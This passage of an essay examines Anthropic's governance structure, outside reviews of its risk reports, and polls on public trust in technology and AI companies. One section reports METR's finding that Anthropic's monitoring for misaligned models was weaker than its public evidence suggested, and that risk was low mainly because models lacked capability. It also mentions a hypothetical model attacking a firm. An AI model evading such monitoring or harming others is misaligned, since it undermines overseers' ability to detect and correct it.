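Since the law leaves so much to directors, it matters who chooses them. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) describes Anthropic as asking its new shareholders for patience while it spends billions. The company gave them almost no power to act if they lose patience. Lichtenberg's *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the company's October 2026 filing creates five classes of common stock and offers only one for sale.

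The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the directors, and its trustees may not directly own the company's shares. On almost everything else, the seven co-founders hold 50.1 percent of the votes through a single special share. They keep those votes even if they give away their shares, as they have pledged to do. Their control ends only if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain in the company that holds the special share.

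Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. Both groups own a great deal of stock. The trust's members do not get richer when the share price rises, which is why the trust looks like the stronger safeguard. He also thinks the trust resembles an ordinary board of good governance more than a body set up to judge AI safety. Since April 2026, though, the trust has been able to demand an outside review of the company's risk reports, and it approves the choice of reviewers.

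*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) observes that Anthropic's structure could protect long-term research from investors who want quick returns, but also gives a few people great authority. Google's founders asked investors for the same trust in 2004 and kept control of the votes, yet the company still abandoned its promise on weapons.

### Outside reviewers

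Anthropic partly replaced its promise to pause with public disclosure. It now publishes a risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals. Williams and Freund welcomed both but pointed out that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The policy requires an outside review only if the trust asks for one, or if a model could automate AI research and the published report leaves out important information.

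METR, which Benton joined after leaving Anthropic, published such a review on 20 October 2026. It examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

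Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the published report led METR's reviewers to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for letting critics see this material, since METR published its findings six days before the company filed to go public. But METR can't make Anthropic improve its monitoring or delay a model. If METR is right about why the risk was low, the protection will shrink as the models improve.

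### Why famous cases cannot give a rate

Critics can say that competition wore down Google's promise on weapons, OpenAI's on profits and Anthropic's on pausing. Defenders can point to a model that OpenAI withheld and to a refusal by Anthropic that put billions of dollars of its revenue at risk. The critics better explain what happened to the two promises that limited how fast a company could grow or how much money it could raise, since the companies gave up both before they had cost much. Narrow limits on how a company's technology can be used are harder to explain, because Google dropped one while Anthropic kept two under heavier pressure.

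These cases became famous because they were dramatic, so they don't show how often companies keep their promises. Suppose a company faces 1,000 decisions in which its mission would cost money, and it keeps to the mission in 900 of them. Suppose also that journalists report 50 of the 100 failures but only 9 of the 900 successes, since a decision not to build a product is rarely news. A reader who knew only those 59 cases would conclude that the company fails about 85 percent of the time, when the true figure is 10 percent. The bias can also run the other way, because companies publicise their sacrifices and may hide most of the occasions when they put money first.

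Researchers can avoid cherry-picking by choosing companies before looking at their conduct. In August 2019, 181 chief executives in the Business Roundtable, an American business group, signed a statement that companies should serve customers, workers and communities as well as shareholders. Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Tim Cook of Apple were among the signers. In *Do Socially Responsible Firms Walk the Talk?*, Aneesh Raghunandan and Shivaram Rajgopal compared the signers' companies with others in the same industries. They found that the signers' companies had broken environmental and labour rules more often, paid more in penalties and spent more on lobbying.

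Regulators may watch famous companies more closely, which would explain part of the difference. The study doesn't show that signing made any company behave worse, but it does show that signing was not a sign of better conduct. Signing also required little of companies. When Lucian Bebchuk and Roberto Tallarita of Harvard asked companies whether their boards had approved the statement, 47 of the 48 that replied said no.

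In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made voluntary commitments on AI safety to the White House. Jennifer Wang and colleagues scored each company's public record on all of them in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The average company earned about half of the available points, and OpenAI did best with 83 percent. The companies did worst on protecting their models from theft, with an average of 17 percent. Strong security is expensive, so the low score may mean that companies neglect the promises that cost most. But the researchers could give points only for what a company had disclosed, so the score may also reflect security measures that companies keep secret.

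## Whether claims to do good win public trust

Pew Research Center's *Americans have become much less positive about tech companies' impact* (2019) reports that the share of Americans who thought technology companies had a positive effect on the way things were going in the country fell from 71 percent in 2015 to 50 percent in 2019. The share who saw a negative effect rose from 17 to 33 percent. The companies kept describing their missions throughout those years, so their claims to do good were at least not enough to keep the public's good opinion.

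### The fall since 2015

Americans lost faith in some other institutions too, but more slowly. The share who thought churches had a positive effect, for example, fell by seven points between 2017 and 2019. Even in 2019, more people thought technology companies helped the country than thought they harmed it.

The decline then seems to have stopped. In January 2024, 53 percent of Americans were positive and 44 percent negative, according to Pew Research Center's *From Businesses and Banks to Colleges and Churches* (2024). The small rise from 50 percent in 2019 may reflect a change from telephone to online polling. In the 2019 telephone poll, 18 percent of people volunteered that the effect was mixed or neutral, or gave no opinion. Hardly anyone skips a question on an online form, so people with mixed views have to pick a side. The method can make a large difference. In 2019, 44 percent of Republicans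 were positive by telephone and 58 percent online.

Technology company leaders now score lower on public trust than the companies did in 2024. *Few Americans have confidence in tech company leaders* (Ludwig, 2026) reports that 33 percent of American adults had confidence in these leaders in November 2026, the lowest share for any group in the survey. Pew usually asks how much confidence people have in a group "to act in the best interests of the public" (Pew Research Center, *Trust in Science Survey*, 2026).

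Technology leaders' last place depends partly on which other groups were on the list. In October 2025, 36 percent of Americans had at least a fair amount of confidence in business leaders, and 28 percent had it in elected officials. At 33 percent, technology leaders would have ranked above elected officials in that survey and close to business leaders in general. Two decades of letters about changing the world have apparently not given Americans more confidence in technology executives than in other executives, but Americans don't have much less confidence in them either.

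### Products, companies and leaders

People can value a product without trusting the company that makes it. Pew Research Center's *Public Attitudes Toward Technology Companies* reports on a survey of 4,594 people in the summer of 2018. In that survey, 74 percent said major technology companies and their products had done more good than bad in their own lives, and 63 percent said the same about society. But only 28 percent trusted the companies to do what is right always or most of the time.

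These answers are consistent. A driver can be grateful for Google's free map and still suspect that the company will misuse her location history. People value popular products, as the companies' defenders point out, but that doesn't make people willing to leave decisions to the companies.

Pew also asked Americans how ethical technology companies were compared with companies in other industries. Sixty-nine percent thought they were about the same, 22 percent less ethical, and 8 percent more ethical. The question tests the claim to be a force for good very directly, and few Americans accepted it. The techlash had begun by then, so the share who thought technology companies were more ethical may have been higher a few years earlier.

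Polls about AI vary in the same way. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) presents a survey, conducted with Bentley University, that covers any business using AI, including banks and supermarkets. Anthropic (2026) hired the polling company YouGov to question 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over about AI companies. Laughlin's *The AI Trust Report* (2026) describes a survey by the research company Morning Consult in which 1,048 adults marked which statements on a list they agreed with.

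| Poll | Who people judged | What the question was about | Share giving the favourable answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ludwig, November 2026 | Technology leaders | Confidence that they will act in the public's interest | 33% |
| Gallup, 2026 | Businesses | Trust, "a lot" or "some", to use AI responsibly | 27% |
| Anthropic, late 2025 | AI companies | Trust to make decisions about how AI is developed and used | 15% |
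| Laughlin, May 2026 | Leaders of American AI companies | Agreement that they are generally credible and trustworthy | 12% |

The last of these numbers may overstate distrust, because people who left the statement unmarked did not necessarily disagree with it. Only 28 percent marked the opposite statement, that untrustworthy people run these companies. About 60 percent marked neither, and many of them probably had no view. The 15 percent in Anthropic's survey is more informative, because people rated other institutions on the same question. Independent experts got 43 percent, the federal government and international bodies 20 percent each, and state and local government 19 percent.

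Anthropic had no obvious reason to exaggerate how little people trust companies like itself, which makes that finding more believable. But it did use the survey to promote its own policy proposals, including mandatory safety testing. The large sample reduces the random error to about half a percentage point, but it can't correct for a question that people misunderstand.

Polls disagree about whether Americans trust AI companies more than the government, because the questions are about different tasks. Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* reports that Americans trust the government twice as much as they trust Anthropic to judge whether an AI model is safe. But when Morning Consult asked who could be trusted to use AI responsibly, AI companies did better than the federal government. More people distrusted than trusted each of them, by 14 percentage points for AI companies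 and 28 for the government. People may trust the government more to inspect AI than to use it, since a government could use powerful AI to watch them.

A careful survey has separate questions about the company and the product. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) does this well, with one set of questions on whether the creators of AI models "put safety over profits" and can control what they build, and another on whether people trust the chatbots and robots themselves.

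### More use without more trust

Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026) found in *Americans and AI 2026* that the share of American adults who use AI chatbots rose from 33 percent in 2024 to 49 percent in February 2026. Thirty percent of all adults said that chatbots help their productivity and 5 percent said they hurt it, so about six in ten users think they get more done. But only 16 percent of adults expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years, while 40 percent expected a negative one. Adults were less pessimistic about the effect on themselves, which 23 percent expected to be positive and 31 percent expected to be negative.

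Public trust was already low and has fallen over the past year. Laughlin reports that the share of Americans who do not trust AI at all rose from 27 to 36 percent between August 2025 and May 2026. In the Bentley-Gallup survey, trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 31 to 27 percent.

The decline is less clear over a longer period. The Bentley-Gallup figure is still higher than in 2023 and 2024. Morning Consult's average net trust (the share of people who trust a brand minus the share who distrust it) for ten AI brands was 6 points in January 2025, 12 in October and between 8 and 9 in April 2026. In 2026, 59 percent of Americans told Pew that they had little or no confidence in American companies to develop and use AI responsibly, the same share as in 2024. The safest conclusion is that trust has not grown along with use, which rose by half in two years.

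Young adults use chatbots more than older people do, but their trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30 to 20 percent in a year, and the share with no trust at all rose from 29 to 41 percent. In the Pew survey, 48 percent of people under 30 expected AI to harm society, compared with 37 percent of people aged 50 and over.

Older people are wary of AI too. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), a report by the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI regulation, found that concern rose from 41 percent among voters under 35 to 73 percent among those 65 and over. Net trust in ChatGPT in the United States is highest among people aged 30 to 44, at 26 points, compared with 13 among people under 30 and 10 among those 65 and over. People aged 30 to 44 are more likely to have an established career in which ChatGPT helps them than to be looking for a first job.

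Companies sometimes hope that familiarity will bring trust, and Anthropic's survey gives this some support. The 6 percent of Americans who used AI every day both at work and at home trusted every institution more, including AI companies. But they were younger and better educated than average, and most tended to try new technology early, so they may have trusted AI companies before they used a chatbot. They were also about as likely as everyone else to want the government involved in AI (74 percent compared with 71 percent).

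Other products show that people may like or regret a technology after long use. YouGov's *Technology and Its Effects* (2026) asked Americans how various technologies had affected their own lives. Sixty-five percent rated smartphones positively and 13 percent negatively. The figures were 35 and 30 percent for social media, which most people had used for more than a decade, and 30 and 26 percent for AI.

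### Outside the United States

AI companies tell much the same story about themselves everywhere, but people's responses vary widely from country to country. In Laughlin's comparison of 28 countries, net trust in ChatGPT is 80 points in Nigeria, 73 in India and 56 in Brazil, but 22 in Germany, 18 in the United States, 11 in Britain and 3 in Canada. Over the year to April 2026, it rose by about 10 points in India and 8 in Brazil, and fell slightly in the United States and Canada.

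Morning Consult surveys people online, which leaves out many poor people in Nigeria and India, and richer people tend to trust AI more. In the United States, net trust in AI companies to use AI responsibly was 11 points among people earning over $100,000 and minus 22 among those earning under $50,000. But the gap between Nigeria and the United States is more than 60 points, which is too large to attribute to sampling alone.

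ChatGPT's reputation varies so much between countries that hear the same promise to benefit humanity that local conditions probably matter more than the promise. A student in Lagos who has never had a private tutor gains more from a free chatbot than a student in Toronto who has one, and a Canadian accountant may have more to lose. This would also fit Japan, where trust in ChatGPT and Google's Gemini has risen along with their use. In the United States, trust in Gemini has risen, but trust in ChatGPT has slipped.

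British opinion is closer to American opinion. *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reports that three in five Britons are not fans of the AI giants. In the United States, the AI industry is the tenth most distrusted of the 198 kinds of business that Morning Consult tracks, with tobacco first.

### Whether companies with a mission do better

OpenAI and Anthropic both say they exist to benefit humanity, while Google and Microsoft sell AI alongside many other things. If such missions won trust, people should trust the first two more. Laughlin's figures for March and April 2026 allow a rough comparison. The last column leaves out people who had no opinion.

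| Brand | Trust it | Distrust it | No opinion | Trust it, among people with an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gemini | 38% | 15% | 47% | 72% |
| Microsoft Copilot | 37% | 16% | 47% | 70% |
| Anthropic | 17% | 9% | 73% | 65% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 23% | 44% | 58% |
| Meta AI | 38% | 30% | 32% | 56% |

The two leaders are products of companies that Americans had known for decades before chatbots existed, which suggests that familiarity matters more than a stated purpose. Familiarity can also hurt a brand, as Meta AI shows, since everyone knows Facebook. Anthropic does better than OpenAI, but almost three quarters of Americans have no opinion of it. Those who do probably include many technology workers and investors, who think better of AI companies than most people do.

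Anthropic's refusal in February 2026 to lift its limits on military use was a rare chance to see how the public responds when a company makes a visible sacrifice for a principle. In April, Anthropic's net trust was 1.4 points higher than a year before, a change small enough to be due to chance, while Gemini's had risen by 6 points. People who followed the dispute may well have changed their minds, since many of them downloaded the company's app. But most Americans apparently still had no opinion of Anthropic, even after it had been in the news for weeks.

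AI companies also differ from earlier technology companies in warning about their own products, but most Americans have not taken in this message either. In the May survey, only 13 percent agreed that AI companies are upfront about their products' limitations and risks, and 33 percent agreed that the companies dismiss or downplay legitimate concerns. Presumably few of these people have read Amodei's long essays about catastrophe.

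### Goodwill, suspicion and hypocrisy

Comparing brands such as Google and Anthropic can't isolate the effect of a mission, because the companies differ in too many other ways. Researchers who study companies' good works have looked at the effect more directly and found that claims to do good can help, do nothing or backfire.

Claims to do good help when a company has built up goodwill before something goes wrong. After an accident or a lawsuit, people are more likely to blame bad luck than bad character if the company has a good record. Paul Godfrey, Craig Merrill and Jared Hansen tested this in 2009 with 178 legal and regulatory actions against companies between 1993 and 2003. They compared each company's share price after the news with the price predicted from the movement of the whole market. Companies that had done good works for society at large lost less of their value. Good works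 aimed at the people a company does business with, such as its customers and employees, did not reduce the loss, perhaps because they look more like ordinary self-interest.

The study looked at investors, who may have been guessing how judges and customers would react. Godfrey and his colleagues also could not assign good works to companies at random, so well-run companies may have been better at both charity and handling lawsuits. But the result fits the experiments in which people excused an executive because of his past good deeds.

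Suspicion about motives is the main obstacle to winning trust through claims to do good. In 2006 Yeosun Yoon, Zeynep Gürhan-Canli and Norbert Schwarz reported three experiments on companies with bad reputations. Good works improved a company's image when people thought its motives were sincere, had no effect when the motives were unclear, and made the image worse when the motives seemed insincere. People were most suspicious when the cause obviously served the company, as when a tobacco firm pays for cancer research, and when they heard about the good works from the company itself. A company could avoid the backlash by spending more on the cause than on advertising it.

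By these standards, AI companies are in a difficult position. When they pay for safety research or ask for regulation, the cause is closely tied to the harm their own products might do, and the public hears about it largely from the companies themselves. Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) reports a June poll that asked 1,690 American adults why AI companies propose rules for their own industry. Forty-three percent thought the proposals were mainly meant to benefit the companies, and 9 percent thought they were mainly meant to protect the public. Fifteen percent thought both motives were equally strong, and the remaining third were unsure.

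A company that claims to do good also sets a standard it can fail to meet. In a 2009 study, Tillmann Wagner, Richard Lutz and Barton Weitz showed people a company's statement about its social responsibility and news that it had behaved otherwise. The company seemed more hypocritical when people read the statement before the news than when they read the news first. A company that seems hypocritical can end up worse off than if it had made no statement. The damage was smaller when the company had admitted in advance that it might sometimes fall short.

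A company's reputation for doing good can soften the public's reaction to misconduct, or it can make the company look hypocritical. Which effect is stronger probably depends on how closely the misconduct matches the company's claims. Suppose hackers steal customers' private messages from two companies, one known for giving computers to schools and the other for years of advertising how well it protects privacy. The first may get some sympathy because it seems generous and unlucky. The second is likely to look hypocritical because it failed to do what it advertised, and news articles about the leak will probably mention its advertisements.

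Google took a risk in 2018 when it made a specific promise not to build AI for weapons. A motto like Facebook's, to bring the world closer together, is safer because nobody can easily show that the company failed. A company that cares mainly about its image therefore has a reason to prefer vague promises, although specific ones are more useful to everyone else.

### Experiments with messages about AI

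In *AI-washing*, Nyilasy and Gangadharbatla (2025) describe an experiment in which 401 people judged a company that either claimed to use AI or denied it, truthfully or falsely. People judged a company that falsely denied using AI more harshly than one that truthfully denied it, because they felt betrayed. They did not seem to mind when a company falsely claimed to use AI. If the same holds for claims about doing good, companies can exaggerate while losing little trust, but risk losing much more if they are caught hiding something. It may well not hold, because people may object more to a false boast about protecting children than to one about software, which they may see as ordinary salesmanship.

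Specific, relevant information seems to help more than a label. SMU's *AI models in body-positivity ads feels hypocritical; disclosures can help* describes research on advertisements that celebrate real bodies but use AI-generated models. Labeling the models as AI-generated did not repair the brand's image. Adding one sentence, which explained that the system had learned only from licensed photographs of real people with diverse bodies, raised the brand's ratings to the level of brands that used no AI. However, the researchers measured how people rated the brand, and a false explanation might have raised the ratings just as much.

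*Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability* (Brodeur, Cook and Valenta, 2025) reports an experiment in which a representative sample of 2,142 Americans read either positive or negative messages about AI's effect on the environment. Those who read positive messages became more optimistic about that effect, more willing to subsidise AI and less willing to regulate it. Nachtwey and Seidl think that solutionism helps companies avoid regulation, and Zuboff collected examples of executives trying to use it that way, but neither work could show that such arguments change people's minds. The experiment shows that they can, at least on one subject and for a few minutes.

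The messages in that study, however, were about AI, not the virtue of the people who make it. People could accept that AI will help the environment without liking OpenAI any better. This may be how technology companies benefit politically from their claims in a country that doesn't trust them. Anthropic's survey is consistent with this: 48 percent of Americans put curing diseases among their three greatest hopes for AI, while 15 percent trust AI companies to make decisions about it. A politician who wants those cures may treat the industry leniently without believing claims about its leaders' motives.

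None of these experiments tested the message specific to frontier AI companies, that their product is dangerous and they are the careful ones. Researchers could test it fairly easily by showing one group this message, another an ordinary promise to improve the world, and a third a plain description of the company. They would ask all three groups about trust and regulation, tell them that one of the company's models had attacked another firm, and ask again. Those who read the warning should forgive the attack more easily than the other groups if the warning works as an admission in advance, but should be angrier than them if it works as a boast about being careful.

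### Jobs, scandals and party politics

Outside an experiment, everyone hears the companies' claims alongside news of layoffs, lawsuits and elections, so a poll can't show whether trust would have fallen more or less without the claims. But some of the changes in trust that polls recorded fit other explanations well.

Public trust in technology companies depends partly on party politics. Between 2019 and 2021, the share of Republicans who thought these companies had a positive effect on the country fell from 58 to 38 percent, while Democrats' views hardly changed. Facebook and Twitter suspended Donald Trump's accounts in January 2021. *Americans' Views of Technology Companies* (Anderson, 2024) reports that by 2024, 71 percent of Republicans believed major technology companies favoured liberal views, and 93 percent thought it likely that social media sites deliberately censored political opinions.

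After the 2024 election, in which several prominent technology investors backed Trump, Republicans became less distrustful of AI companies than Democrats. The share of Republicans with little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly fell from 60 to 53 percent by early 2026, while the share of Democrats rose from 59 to 65 percent. These changes cancelled out, so the national figure stayed at 59 percent. People seem to have been judging which party the companies sided with, since the companies' missions did not become more attractive to Republicans or less attractive to Democrats in those two years.

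The earlier fall is different because both parties lost faith by similar amounts between 2015 and 2019. Scandals are a more likely cause. In March 2018, for example, the public learned that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users. Facebook had promised openness and connection, so perceived hypocrisy may have made the reaction worse, but there is no way to test how the public would have reacted without those promises.

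General distrust also explains part of the trend. Between January 2019 and October 2025, confidence in business leaders fell from 46 to 36 percent. Confidence in scientists fell from 86 to 77 percent, although they had made no promises about social media.

Fear of job losses has grown alongside distrust of AI. Seventy-nine percent of Americans now expect AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years, up from 73 percent in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share rose by 13 points in the same year that their trust in businesses fell by 10 points. Young adults who can't find work may distrust companies that boast of automating it, but they may also be reacting to deepfakes or to their friends' opinions of AI. Two figures that move together in one year are weak evidence that one caused the other.

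Job fears also vary by party. The Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) found that 50 percent of employed Democrats were worried about losing their job or some of their hours to AI, compared with 32 percent of Republicans. When Anthropic asked about job losses in general, the gap was only 5 points (67 against 62 percent). To separate the effect of job fears on trust from the effect of party, a pollster would have to follow the same people over several years and check whether, within each party, those who became more afraid for their jobs later lost trust.

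### When distrust is warranted

AI companies and some pollsters treat low trust as a problem to solve. Laughlin, for instance, calls it a growing threat to the industry. The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued since her 2002 Reith Lectures that more trust is the wrong aim, because people can trust the wrong person. Trust is an attitude, while being trustworthy means being competent, honest and reliable at a particular task. People do well to trust those who are trustworthy and no one else.

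It matters how a company wins trust. Suppose four of ten companies are trustworthy, and Rosa, a typical person, can't tell which, so she trusts 30 percent of each group. On average she is right about 5.4 of the ten, because she trusts 1.2 of the four good ones and distrusts 4.2 of the six bad ones. If all ten then publish moving mission statements and her trust in both groups doubles to 60 percent, she is right about only 4.8. If an inspector's reports had instead doubled her trust in the good companies alone, she would have been right about 6.6.

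Mission statements are of little use in judging whether to trust a company, because a bad company can write one as easily as a good one. A better signal is something an untrustworthy company would be reluctant to do, such as giving up a large contract or letting critics publish what they find. *Trust in AI* (2024), a review of earlier research, reports that people may trust a company less if they think it is only pretending to follow ethical guidelines. It also describes the view that public trust requires an outside authority to check how companies interpret their own principles.

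On this account, Americans are right to be wary of letting AI companies decide how AI is developed. The companies may be competent and even honest, but they have billions of dollars at stake in those decisions, and several have already withdrawn promises that became inconvenient. It makes less sense to distrust a product with a good record because of who made it. If Kenyan patients refused to let their clinicians use software that catches errors because they disliked OpenAI's chief executive, they would harm themselves.

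When the public distrusts every company, companies also have less reason to be careful. Most people in 2018 thought technology companies were no better or worse than other companies. If the public can't distinguish a careful AI company from a careless one, the careful one gains few customers by being careful, and the race to the top that Anthropic hopes for loses one of its main incentives. Better information would help the careful company, but people would believe it only if it came from someone else.

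Most Americans want the government to do some of that checking. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, voters preferred government-led safety standards to company-led ones by 62 to 24 percent, and mandatory government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65 to 22. An advocacy group chose those questions, but Anthropic's survey also found that 71 percent want the government involved. Yet 67 percent have little or no confidence that the government will regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. People can reasonably want government oversight and doubt that it will be done well. METR's review of Anthropic's risk report gave people better grounds for judging the company than its mission does, but few of the 73 percent who have no opinion of Anthropic are likely to read it.
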